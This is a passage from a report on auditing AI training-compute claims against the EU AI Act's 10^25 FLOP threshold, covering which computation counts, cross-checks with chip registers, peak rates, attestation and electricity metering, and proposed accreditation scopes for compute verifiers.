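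The European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to a model's capabilities when deciding whether the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It lists some of what to include and exclude.

| Computation | Must the developer count it? | What the auditor has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters | Yes | Whether the list of phases is complete |
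| Generating synthetic data that outsiders cannot access | Yes, including discarded data | How much the developer generated |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | Whether outsiders can really access it |
| Training weights (parameters) that become part of the model | Yes | Where the starting weights came from |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No | Whether the new model also took over the parent's weights |
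| Training a separate model that scores outputs | No | Whether its jobs appear separately in the logs |
| Research that only taught the developers something | No | Whether any of its data or weights survive in the model |
| Evaluations and other purely diagnostic work | No | Whether those jobs changed the model |
| Recomputation to save memory | No | Which utilisation figure the developer used |

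In the earlier example of a misunderstood 40%, the legal definition counted every operation the chips perform. The European guidelines, however, let developers leave out recomputation, so an MFU is the right figure under them. An auditor should not apply the whole European list in California, where the law defines the total differently.

Developers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission allows this margin because precise estimates are difficult, especially before training is complete. It also expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, so the auditor should ask for that documentation first.

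For the invented claim of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the margin runs from about 2.2 to 4.0 × 10^25, which is entirely above the EU's threshold of 10^25. But a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and still be within the margin. For any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, the auditor should look for better evidence instead of accepting the margin.

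The margin covers uncertainty in an estimate, so it should not excuse a known omission. If the developer has left out a phase that the guidelines count, the auditor should record an error, even if it amounts to only 5%.

A drafter should check for newer versions of these rules. In May 2026, the official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still listed only the version of 18 July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the date as 18 July 2026, which is probably a misprint for 2025. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission uses them to guide enforcement, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the AI Act in July 2026 without suspending or deferring the duties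 for general-purpose models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has also published answers to frequently asked questions, which cover compute thresholds.

### Usual omissions

**Restarts.** When a run crashes, it restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats the lost steps. If the invented run saves a checkpoint every 250 steps, as Apertus did, each crash loses about 13 minutes of work on average. With a crash every five hours, the run would repeat about 4% of its work, or 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The hardware estimate normally includes the lost steps, but the model estimate does not. The Commission does not mention them. They contributed nothing to the final model, so the developer can probably exclude them, but it should have to disclose doing so.

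A developer may stop a run after a month and start another. If the new run starts from random weights, the new model keeps nothing from the old run, even though the developers learned from it, and the guidelines exclude the old run's compute. If the new run starts from a saved copy of the old run's model, the compute used to reach that copy counts.

A project can use a lot of computation outside its final training runs. *LinMix* (2026), a small study of training data, used about 34,000 chip-hours for its reported experiments and about 51,000 for the whole project, including preliminary work and failed jobs. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the next version of the Swiss model, accounts for roughly 2 million chip-hours in logged training runs, while its developers received 9 million over the whole project. The logged figure leaves out post-training (the later tuning of the model's behaviour),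 evaluation, experiments, idle time and some training phases. Only some of these omitted hours belong in a legal total, so the auditor has to sort them job by job.

**Synthetic data.** Generating text takes only forward passes, which use about two operations per active parameter for each token. Suppose the invented developer used a model of the same size to generate 5 trillion tokens, kept the best tenth for training and published none of it. It must count 2 × 260 billion × 5 trillion = 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If it counted only the data it kept, it would report a tenth of that. These jobs often run on different servers from the training, so the auditor has to ask for their logs separately. The compute used to generate publicly accessible data is excluded, so a developer can lower its total by publishing the data.

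In distillation, a new model is trained to imitate the outputs of an existing one, its parent. The developer need not count the compute used to train the parent, so a model below the threshold can get much of its ability from a parent far above it. That may be a weakness in the rule, but an auditor has to apply it. If the developer instead made the new model by removing layers from the parent and training what remained, the parent's training counts, because the new model contains the parent's weights. It is less clear whether the compute used to generate the parent's outputs for the new model counts. This looks very much like generating synthetic data, so the auditor should ask how the developer treated it.

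**Reinforcement learning.** Suppose the invented developer left out a reinforcement-learning stage that used 2,000 of the same chips for 60 days at 20% utilisation. The missing compute is

2,000 × 5,184,000 s × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.20 ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

or about 6% of the true total of 3.3 × 10^25.

The auditor can test this figure with a model estimate. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes another six. If the developer trained on everything the model generated, the stage should have produced about 1 trillion tokens. A record of 100 billion would mean utilisation was much lower or the developer discarded most of the attempts.

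Reinforcement learning may also continue after the developer has reported its total computation. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports that training and evaluating its largest reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 chips. After releasing that model, the developers continued their best reinforcement-learning run for 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as a new version. The extra training added about 8% to the chip-hours. The auditor therefore has to establish which version the developer's report covers.

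### A check on Apertus

Apertus is a good test case for both estimates because its developers published most of the inputs. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens and estimate that this took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. They report around 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures, downtime and early performance problems. The chips' peak rate is about 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, the same as the H100's.

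| Estimate | Result (FLOP) | Difference from published total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × P × D | 6.30 × 10^24 | −7% |
| The same, with attention to earlier tokens only | 6.54 × 10^24 | −3% |
| The same, with attention between all pairs of tokens | 6.78 × 10^24 | +1% |
| 6 million chip-hours at the Commission's assumed 50% | 1.07 × 10^25 | +58% |
| 6 million chip-hours at 38% to 43% | 8.1 to 9.2 × 10^24 | +20% to +36% |

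The model estimate works well. Its main uncertainty is how to count attention, for which the table uses the model's 80 layers, its width of 8,192 and texts of 4,096 tokens. Some software skips comparisons with later tokens, which the model cannot use, while some formulas count them. The published total is closest to the estimate that includes them.

The hardware estimate depends heavily on utilisation. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* cites the range of 38% to 43% that Meta reported for its Llama 3.1 models, and an auditor might well borrow it. The published compute total for Apertus implies a utilisation of only about 32%. If the auditor used the Commission's figure of 50%, Apertus would appear to exceed the EU's threshold.

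A more useful check starts from the measured speed. At full scale, each chip processed 723 tokens a second. At that rate, 6 million chip-hours is enough to process 15.6 trillion tokens, 4% more than the developers reported, so the auditor can conclude that the chip-hours, speed and token count are consistent. These three figures don't confirm the FLOP total by themselves, because they don't show how many operations each token took. They also all come from the developers, although outsiders can examine the published code, data-preparation scripts and checkpoints.

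An auditor can also overestimate compute by combining two reasonable figures that cover different periods. The developers estimate that a realistic run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, including overheads. The measured speed corresponds to a utilisation of about 33% while the chips were training. Using both figures would give 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, again above the EU's threshold. This is too high because the 90 days include time when the chips were not training. Average utilisation over the full 90 days would be about 21%.

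*Apertus 1.5* shows how training compute accumulates across model versions. Its developers continued training the existing models, and the larger one took another 1.5 million logged chip-hours. At 32% utilisation, that adds about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Since the compute used to train the earlier weights also counts, the cumulative total would be about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, excluding the long-context phases and post-training. This is below 10^25 but within the 30% margin. An auditor who looked only at the new version's logs would report about a fifth of the total.

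### What a compute auditor should be able to do

A verifier could use the following abilities as testable competence criteria.

- Work out the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model from its configuration file.
- Calculate the number of training tokens from the steps and the tokens per step, including repeated data and changes between phases.
- Decide whether attention adds enough to matter, and calculate how much.
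- Link all the scheduler jobs that belong to one run, and add up their chip-hours without counting servers as chips.
- Multiply out the parallelism settings and explain any difference from the number of chips in the log.
- Identify whether a utilisation figure is MFU, HFU or the share of time a chip was busy, and convert HFU to MFU when the recomputation setting is known.
- Match each utilisation figure to the period it covers, and reject a calculation that combines calendar days with the utilisation of productive hours.
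- Trace every input back to its source, and recognise when one estimate was used to produce the other.
- Tell from the first checkpoint and the start of the loss curve whether a run began from random numbers or from existing weights.
- Compare the times of two checkpoints with the claimed speed of training.
- Sort a list of jobs into those that count under a given legal definition, those that don't, and those that need a ruling.
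- Estimate the compute of an omitted synthetic-data or reinforcement-learning phase from incomplete records, and state how uncertain the result is.
- Work out whether the remaining uncertainty could put the true total on the other side of a legal threshold, and name the record that would settle it.

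## Skills for checking accelerators and data-center power meters

The hardware estimate starts from the number of chips, their peak rate and the hours they ran. An auditor who reads only job logs gets the chip count and the hours from software that the developer controls. An auditor with the right skills can also check the developer's claim against the chip seller's records and the electricity supplier's meters, which the developer did not produce.

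### Counting the chips

The auditor begins with the developer's asset register, which should give the serial number, model, location and dates of service of each server and its chips. The auditor tests the register with two samples. First, the auditor picks some servers from the register and finds them in the building, which catches entries for machines that do not exist. Then the auditor picks servers in the building and looks them up in the register, which catches machines that the developer left out. The second sample matters more near a threshold, because a developer gains by leaving chips out. If 5% of the servers in the building are missing from the register, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

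Neither sample will reveal a building the auditor doesn't know about, but purchase records may. Suppose the supplier confirms it delivered 12,000 chips and took back 300. If the register lists 10,000, the developer has to explain what happened to the other 1,700. The auditor should get the serial numbers directly from the supplier, since the developer could edit its own copies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, also relies on chip inventories and adds satellite and aerial surveillance, because data centers give off a lot of heat. An auditor working for a single client will rarely have such images.

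The auditor has to count occupied chip positions over time rather than serial numbers. Chips fail during a 90-day run and technicians replace them, so a job that never used more than 10,000 chips at once might involve 10,300 serial numbers. The auditor also has to know which version of a product is installed. Nvidia's H100 comes as a plug-in card and as a module for server boards, and the card has only about three quarters of the module's peak dense 16-bit throughput.

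Network maps provide another way to count chips. Switches record which ports are in use, and in many clusters each accelerator has its own port, so the number of active ports should roughly match the number of chips. The map may also show a link to a second hall that the register omits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes devices that record a random sample of the traffic between chips or servers, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. These devices would help inspectors check a finished run only if somebody had installed them before it began.

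If the developer rents its chips, the auditor usually cannot walk through the data center and has to rely on the cloud provider's records. An invoice, which may be in server-hours, shows what the developer paid for, including reserved servers that stood idle. It may leave out capacity covered by free credits or supplied by a cloud company that is also an investor. The auditor should therefore ask the provider for a usage record covering all of the developer's accounts.

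### Finding the right peak rate

A chip's peak rate can differ by a factor of more than 30 between number formats. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, list these dense peaks for Nvidia's A100:

| Number format | Dense peak (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units | 19.5 |
| TF32, a shortened 32-bit format, on its matrix units | 156 |
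| 16-bit floating point, on its matrix units | 312 |
| 8-bit integers, on its matrix units | 624 |

An auditor may not be able to determine which peak rate applies from the label in a configuration file. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) ran training jobs labelled "float32" with a software setting that lets the A100 use TF32 instead. They correctly used a peak of 156 trillion operations per second, eight times the rate that an auditor going by the label might choose.

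It is also easy to list the wrong peak, as their table seems to do for the L4, a smaller Nvidia chip. The table gives 30.3 trillion for 32-bit work and 121 trillion for 16-bit work, a ratio of four, while the L40, from the same generation, has a ratio of two. The 30.3 trillion is probably the rate of the L4's ordinary units, and the matching figure for its matrix units would be about 60 trillion.

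Mistaking a sparse rating for a dense one causes a twofold error. Nvidia has advertised 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic in its data sheet for the H100 module, with a footnote that the figure assumes sparsity. The dense rate is half that, and the auditor should normally use it because ordinary training does not skip zeros as the sparse rating requires. If the invented developer had used a sparse peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s and left its 40% utilisation unchanged, its total would have doubled to 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

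The total doubles only if the developer multiplies the sparse peak by a utilisation figure measured against the dense peak. Engineers who measured the run's speed against the sparse peak would have reported 20% utilisation, and multiplying that by the sparse peak would still give 3.1 × 10^25. The more dangerous mistake is to multiply that 20% by the dense peak, which halves the total. A developer that used 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would then report 8 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold. The auditor has to find out whether the engineers calculated utilisation from the same peak that the developer used to calculate the total.

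A chip throttles, or slows its clock, when it becomes too hot or reaches its power limit, so it can no longer reach its rated peak. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025), a study of clusters with Nvidia H200 and AMD MI250 chips, found that giving each chip more data at a time raised peak power and temperature but did not always speed up training, partly because the chips throttled. If the utilisation figure comes from the speed of the whole run, it already includes the slowdown, and deducting the slowdown again would understate total compute. But if the developer measured utilisation in a ten-minute test on cool chips, the auditor needs the clock-speed logs for the rest of the run.

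**Mixed fleets.** Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 chips were A100s, with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s each, and the other 6,000 had the claimed peak of 10^15. The fleet's combined peak would be 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s instead of 10^19, and at 40% utilisation the total would be 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Different chips rarely have the same utilisation, so the auditor should calculate the FLOP for each type separately.

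### What activity counters record

Enskat and Wiesner found that "GPU utilisation", the share of time that monitoring software reports a chip as busy, is a poor measure of how much arithmetic the chip does. They ran nearly 3,000 small training jobs on six types of GPU and varied the batch size, the number of text samples a chip processes at once. With one sample at a time, the jobs achieved only about 1% of peak arithmetic, but the counters on the Nvidia chips showed 40% to 55%. The counter on AMD's MI210 showed 100% at every batch size because it records only whether the chip is active.

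An auditor can still use such counters to see when a chip was busy. If chips were active for a week after the developer says training ended, the auditor should ask why. More detailed counters record activity in particular parts of a chip, such as its matrix units, and are better evidence that the chip was doing arithmetic. But what they record differs between manufacturers and chip generations, and the developer's own software collects the readings.

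### What attestation can prove today

In attestation, a chip proves its identity with a cryptographic signature. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how this works on Nvidia's chips. Each chip contains a unique secret key and has a certificate for it. The chip combines the secret key with measurements of its firmware (its built-in software) to create a second key, which it uses to sign its reports. The checking software follows a chain of five certificates to a root certificate, then examines the signed report.

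According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the attestation result shows that the chip is a genuine Nvidia Hopper GPU running in confidential mode, which protects data from the server's owner. On the newer Blackwell chips, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. However, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) notes that a customer who rents several Blackwell GPUs cannot yet use this evidence to verify the program that manages the links between them or its routing tables.

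For a compute audit, attestation is useful mainly for showing that chips exist. An auditor could send every declared chip a fresh random number to sign within the same few minutes. If 10,000 different chips return valid signatures, the developer has access to at least 10,000 genuine ones. It could still have borrowed some of them from elsewhere, because attestation does not establish where a machine is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tries to fill this gap. A developer that wants to understate its fleet can also leave chips out of the test. Attestation done after a run has ended proves nothing about that run unless the developer saved signed reports at the time.

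No such report gives a total in FLOP. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that chips "could be designed to" provide signed measurements of training activity. A technical expert should be able to explain the difference between these reports and those possible measurements to a lead auditor who has heard that the chips are "attested".

### Following the electricity to the rack

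Electricity normally enters a data center through the utility's meter. It passes through transformers and switchgear to an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which bridges short outages, and then through distribution units to the racks. Some of it goes to cooling and lighting instead. The auditor should draw this path and mark every meter on it, because a reading is useful only if the auditor knows which equipment it covers.

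A meter's accuracy class states its largest permitted error under specified conditions, which is 1% for class 1 and 2% for class 2. *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2026), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, requires class 2 or better for measuring data-center energy and recommends class 1.

Large feeds carry too much current for a meter to measure directly. A current transformer scales the current down by a fixed ratio, for example from 2,000 amperes to 5, and the meter multiplies its reading back up. Current transformers have their own accuracy classes, but the worst errors usually come from installation:

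- If somebody sets the meter for a 1,600-to-5 transformer when the installed one is 2,000-to-5, every reading is 20% too low.
- If the transformer on one of three equally loaded phases is disconnected, the meter misses a third of the energy.
- If one is installed backwards, its phase cancels another, and the meter records only a third of the true energy.

None of these errors would appear on the meter's certificate, so the auditor has to compare the transformer's nameplate with the meter's settings, and compare the readings for the three phases with one another. To check calibration, the auditor matches the certificate to the meter's serial number and asks for the error that the technician found before adjusting the meter, because that error affected the readings during the run.

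**Sampling and gaps.** A kilowatt-hour meter keeps a running total of energy, so if its log is missing six days, the readings on either side still give the energy used in between. A kilowatt meter records only power at particular moments, so the energy used during a gap has to be estimated. ISO/IEC accepts kilowatt meters only in existing data centers that lack kilowatt-hour meters, and only if the readings are automatic and at most five minutes apart. Power can change a great deal in five minutes, because language-model training often alternates between high and low demand. But readings every five minutes add up to about 26,000 over 90 days, so most of the random error averages out.

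An auditor should ask for the sampling interval of power measurements, because published accounts of the same data can disagree. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports metering one server with eight H100s at one-minute intervals. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reuses the data but gives the interval as five minutes. The auditor should also ask which type of average a power figure is. One of the runs had a median power of 6.26 kW and lasted 5.25 hours. Multiplying these gives 33 kWh, but the reported energy is 30 kWh. The average power listed for this run in the 2025 paper, 5.76 kW, gives the correct result.

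### PUE and shared loads

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The ISO/IEC standard defines three categories of PUE, which differ in where the computing energy is measured.

| Category | Where the meter is | What the computing figure includes by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Output of the UPS | Losses and other equipment between the UPS and the servers |
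| 2 | Output of the distribution units | Losses and other equipment after those units |
| 3 | Input of the computing equipment | Nothing but computing equipment, if the meter is in the right place |

A category 1 PUE figure makes the data center look more efficient because it counts some losses as computing energy. The auditor should therefore never compare two PUE figures without checking their categories. Even in category 3, the computing energy includes storage, network equipment and rack fans, so it is higher than the energy used by the accelerators alone.

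PUE by definition covers twelve months, so a 90-day run needs what the standard calls an interim PUE, measured over those 90 days. If the example data center had an annual PUE of 1.2 but only 1.1 during a winter run, dividing its total energy by 1.2 would understate the computing energy by about as much as 900 accelerators use. Calculating a measured PUE requires measuring the computing energy, so the auditor should ask for that reading and use it directly.

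The utility's meter may not capture all the energy a site uses. If the site has its own gas turbines, the auditor must add their output. If a neighbouring plant supplies chilled water, under the standard the heat removed is converted into electricity using the supplier's factor, or 0.4 if that factor is unknown. At 0.4, 10 GWh of cooling counts as 4 GWh of electricity. When offices and a data center share chillers, the operator cannot report an ordinary PUE unless it meters each part's share, although the standard provides variants for such cases. When two AI developers rent halls in one building, the auditor also needs meters for each hall, because the building's bill does not show whose chips used the power.

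### Power readings from the chips themselves

GPUs also report their own power, and developers often log these readings because they are free. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) tested the built-in readings of more than 70 Nvidia GPUs, from the Fermi generation to Hopper. It checked about 20 of the GPUs against an external meter and found that most were accurate to within about 5%. Nvidia's documentation listed a maximum error of 5 watts, but a 5% error on a GPU drawing 700 watts is 35 watts. The H100s were in a university cluster and at a cloud provider, so they were probably not checked against the external meter. The study predates the Blackwell generation.

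Timing can cause larger errors. The A100's sensor averages power over only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. When a test load switched on and off in step with the sensor, the error in measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding small delays to the load brought this below 5%. The H100's "instant" reading has the same gap, while its "average" reading covers a full second, so an auditor has to know which one the developer logged. In a long training run, the errors from these gaps should mostly average out, but the 5% error will not if it has the same cause on every chip.

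*PowerSensor3* (2025) adds that Nvidia's sensors update only about ten times a second. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites Nvidia's documentation for an error of 5%, whereas Yang and colleagues cite it for an error of 5 watts. The documentation may have changed, so the auditor should check the version that covers the driver in use.

Chip readings leave out the processors, memory and fans elsewhere in the server, and they pass through software that the developer controls. They are useful for identifying which chips were busy, but a meter on the rack's electricity supply is better evidence of total energy.

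### The energy check on the invented claim

Suppose each accelerator, with its share of the server, draws 1.4 kW on average. Then 90 days, or 2,160 hours, require

10,000 × 1.4 kW × 2,160 h = 30.2 GWh

At a PUE of 1.2, the whole site uses 36.3 GWh for the run. After subtracting other loads, the auditor compares these figures with the server meter readings and the utility bill.

The check works best against a false number of chips. The previous section described a developer that claims only 3,050 chips in order to report 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At 1.4 kW each, those chips would use 9.2 GWh in 90 days. If the server meters show 30.2 GWh, higher power draw per chip cannot explain the whole difference, because servers have a maximum rating. If that rating is 1.7 kW per accelerator, 3,050 of them could use at most 11.2 GWh over the same period. Something else must have used the other 19 GWh, which is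 enough for at least 5,200 more accelerators. To defend its claim, the developer would have to show what that equipment was and what it did.

A low reading is weaker evidence because chips can draw much less than their maximum. If the meters showed 10 GWh for the claimed 21.6 million chip-hours, the average would be 0.46 kW per chip, which is far too low for busy chips of this kind but enough for idle ones. The auditor could rule out 90 days of training at full speed, but could not conclude that the developer didn't own the chips.

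The assumed power per chip matters more than the meter's accuracy. In the invented run, a 1% meter error changes the estimated number of accelerators by about 100, while assuming 1.3 kW per chip instead of 1.4 kW changes it by nearly 770. The H100 has almost the same peak rate as the invented chip, but the H100 server that Latif and colleagues metered drew only 0.99 kW per chip while training a language model. If the invented developer used such servers, 30.2 GWh would be enough to run about 14,100 chips, and an auditor who assumed 1.4 kW would miss more than 4,000 of them.

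The auditor should use the manufacturer's rating as the upper limit on a server's power draw, and measurements from the same type of server for the expected value. The nine H100 workloads that Newkirk and colleagues analysed each averaged 76% or less of the server's rated 10.2 kW, and estimates based on the rating were wrong by 27% to 37%.

### Why energy does not give the number of operations

Power rises as chips do more work, but it does not start from zero. Latif and colleagues recorded these values for their eight-chip server:

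| Activity | GPU utilisation | Median power | Share of stress-test power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Not reported | 1.86 kW | 22% |
| Training an image classifier, small batches | 36% | 4.68 kW | 56% |
| Training the same classifier, large batches | 77% | 6.26 kW | 74% |
| Training a 13-billion-parameter language model | 93% | 7.92 kW | 94% |
| Stress test of chips and processors | 100% | 8.43 kW | 100% |

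The two classifier runs trained the same model on the same images for the same number of passes, so they required nearly the same number of operations. The run with small batches used 123 kWh and the other used 30 kWh. An auditor who converted energy into operations at a fixed rate would have estimated about four times as many operations for the first run.

Enskat and Wiesner found an even wider gap between useful arithmetic and power when they reduced the batch size from 128 to 1. Useful arithmetic fell from between 28% and 44% of peak to less than 1.3%, but power fell only to about 60% of its earlier level. A batch size of 1 would make no sense for training a large model, but chips in large training runs also spend time waiting for one another. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) reports that going from 128 to 2,048 GPUs cut throughput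 per chip by 37%, while total power rose roughly in line with the number of chips.

Under controlled conditions, power readings can support a utilisation figure. Enskat and Wiesner found that power rises almost linearly with utilisation when arithmetic, rather than memory, limits the speed. Using a separate formula for each chip, number format and batch size, they predicted power to within about 1% on single GPUs running known jobs. Estimating utilisation from power is less precise. On the A100, each percentage point of utilisation adds about 4.5 watts. If the chip draws 300 watts, a 5% sensor error is 15 watts, or more than three points. For a run at 40% utilisation, this error alone makes the compute total uncertain by about 8%.

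An auditor could easily read too much into other published figures. In Newkirk and colleagues' table, two language-model runs each draw about 7.7 kW per server, although one has 41 times as many operations per server in each training step as the other. Because the steps differ in length, these figures do not show how many operations each run performed per kilowatt-hour.

A dishonest developer can exploit the uncertainty. Kimpson and colleagues asked how much extra computation could hide behind an honest-looking electricity reading. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the chip stores them and its voltage, all of which the developer controls. The developer can do its declared work cheaply and spend the saved energy on something else. The energy reading limits the hidden work to

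(range of energy per declared operation × declared operations + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues calculate from measurements on A100s that, in the worst case, hidden work could equal 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure exceeds 1 because hidden work can use a faster format. This limit is deliberately cautious, and real hardware may not be able to reach it. But a schedule designed to match the expected energy hid at least 0.41 times the machine's capacity.

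The invented fleet could perform 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at its peak. If the 0.41 limit applied to it, the developer could hide 3.2 × 10^25 operations, about as many as it declared. The strictest extra conditions, which include letting the inspecting party rerun the declared work, lower the limit to 0.059, or 4.6 × 10^24 operations. These figures are illustrative because the chips are different, but they are still a good reason not to treat a normal electricity bill as proof that the developer declared all its computing.

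Even an exact count of the operations the chips executed would not give the legal total, because it would include recomputation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which the declared total is 10^25 FLOP but the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

### What emissions verifiers already know about meters

The European Commission's 2012 guidance note on competence lists the metering knowledge that an emissions team needs. Much of it is useful for compute.

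| Knowledge expected in emissions verification | Use in a compute audit | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice, maintenance and calibration of measuring devices | Electricity meters and current transformers | Yes, with electrical training |
| Measurement points and sampling rates | Position of each meter and its logging interval | Yes |
| Missing data and cautious ways to fill gaps | Gaps in power and chip logs | Yes |
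| Combining uncertainties, using ISO's guide to measurement uncertainty | Adding up errors in meters, PUE and power per chip | Yes |
| Measuring systems outside the company's control | Meters belonging to a utility, landlord or cloud provider | Yes |
| Evidence that corroborates the reported data | Comparing bills, meters and job logs | Yes |
| Calculation factors for fuels | Power per chip | Only in part |
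| Chemical sampling and analysis | None | No |

An auditor who has checked continuous measurement at a nitric acid plant could probably learn to audit electricity meters fairly quickly.

Emissions auditors' experience with calculation factors could mislead them when they audit AI compute. They are used to standard factors for common fuels, but no comparable factor converts kilowatt-hours into FLOP, so they have to unlearn the habit of looking for one.

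### What each specialist should be able to do

One person could have both sets of abilities, but hardware and electrical metering are different trades, so a verifier should test them separately.

A specialist in accelerators should be able to:

- Reconcile a register of serial numbers with deliveries, returns and replacements, and name the chips that remain unexplained.
- Choose a sample of servers in the building that tests whether the register is complete.
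- Compare a network map with the register and point out equipment that appears in only one of them.
- Convert a cloud invoice into chip-hours, and identify idle reservations and missing accounts.
- Find the dense peak for a given chip and number format when the data sheet shows only the sparse rate.
- Establish which peak rate the engineers used to calculate a utilisation figure.
- Calculate the total for a mixed fleet, and tell whether the utilisation figure already includes throttling.
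- State what an attestation report proves about a chip, and what it leaves open about its location, hours of use and operations.

A specialist in electrical metering should be able to:

- Trace a site's electrical diagram from the grid connection to a rack, and list the loads behind each meter.
- Detect a wrong transformer ratio, a missing phase and a reversed transformer from nameplates, settings and readings.
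- Match a calibration certificate to a meter, and apply the error found before adjustment.
- Calculate the energy used across a gap in a kilowatt-hour log, and estimate it for a kilowatt log with a stated uncertainty.
- Identify the category and period of a PUE figure, and reject an annual figure for a 90-day run when better data exist.
- Separate the developer's energy from that of other tenants, and add on-site generation and purchased cooling.
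- Explain what a GPU's own power reading covers and how large its error may be.
- Calculate the fewest chip-hours that could account for a metered amount of energy, and refuse to convert that energy into a FLOP total without further evidence.

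## Drawing scopes and audit teams for compute claims

Few people will have every skill on those lists, so drafters must decide which skills an accreditation body should test in the verifier as a whole and which a team can bring in for a single job. No accreditation body is known to offer scopes for training compute, so the scopes, teams and audit counts below are a proposal.

Under the proposal, two activities need separate scopes only if competence in one does not show competence in the other. An activity is a kind of claim that a client could bring to a verifier, such as the total compute for a run on rented chips. Drafters could divide these claims by the chips used, the type of work, or who ran the data center.

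### Dividing by accelerator family

Scopes could be divided by chip designer, with separate ones for Nvidia's GPUs, AMD's GPUs and Google's TPUs, for example. An auditor who knows only Nvidia hardware would then not be qualified to check a Google invoice, where they might misread "v5p-2048" as 2,048 chips. In Google's v5p generation, the number in the name is the number of cores, and each chip has two, so the customer rented 1,024 chips. In the v6e generation, it is the number of chips.

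The mistake would double that part of the hardware estimate. The team would probably notice, because the estimate from parameters and tokens would stay the same, and a technical expert could briefly explain the error. An auditor who can establish the chip count and the dense peak for one family knows what to ask about the next, so competence mostly carries over and this division fails the test.

It would also leave gaps. During reinforcement learning, a developer may use one manufacturer's chips to generate the model's attempts and another's to train on those attempts, and neither scope clearly covers that stage. A developer using a new chip of its own design would have no accredited verifier until somebody updated the list.

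One could object that any scopes for compute would need expiry dates, because chips change much faster than cement kilns and an accreditation certificate can last five years. According to *Leading AI companies*, a data page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their combined computing power doubled. The average TPU shipped was therefore about 21% more powerful than in the previous quarter.

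Scopes would need to expire, perhaps every two years, only if they were named after chips. The verifier can keep expiry dates in its personnel records instead. An auditor or expert would be approved for particular chip generations and number formats, and would take a short test before working on a new one. The competence criteria can stay general. A criterion such as "find the dense peak for a given chip and number format" will still apply when the H100 is no longer used.

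Someone would still have to review the list of scopes periodically. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommended reviewing that chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases (statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*). Two years seems about right for compute scopes too.

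### Dividing by workload

Dividing the scopes by workload would give one each for pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference (running a trained model, for example to produce synthetic data).

Competence in auditing pre-training does not carry over reliably to reinforcement learning. Suppose the invented model generates 4 trillion tokens of attempts during reinforcement learning, and the developer trains it on the best 1 trillion. Generating the attempts takes 2 × 260 billion × 4 trillion = 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and training on the selected ones takes 6 × 260 billion × 1 trillion = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. An auditor who has checked only pre-training may apply the pre-training formula to the 1 trillion tokens and miss the compute used for generation, which is more than half of the stage's total. Workload scopes would bar that auditor's firm from auditing reinforcement learning until it had shown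 competence in it.

Clients don't divide along these three scopes. The European Commission gave each CBAM activity group its own scope, explaining that accreditation bodies could then judge a verifier against criteria specific to that group. Separate scopes work there because a factory can make cement without making fertiliser. A model above 10^25 FLOP has nearly always gone through both pre-training and some later tuning, and the legal total covers both. A verifier accredited only for pre-training could give an opinion to almost no one, so every verifier would need all three scopes, which amounts to a single scope with a longer list of criteria.

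Even if a developer only adds reinforcement learning to somebody else's open model, its auditor has to deal with pre-training, because the European guidelines count the compute used to produce the original weights.

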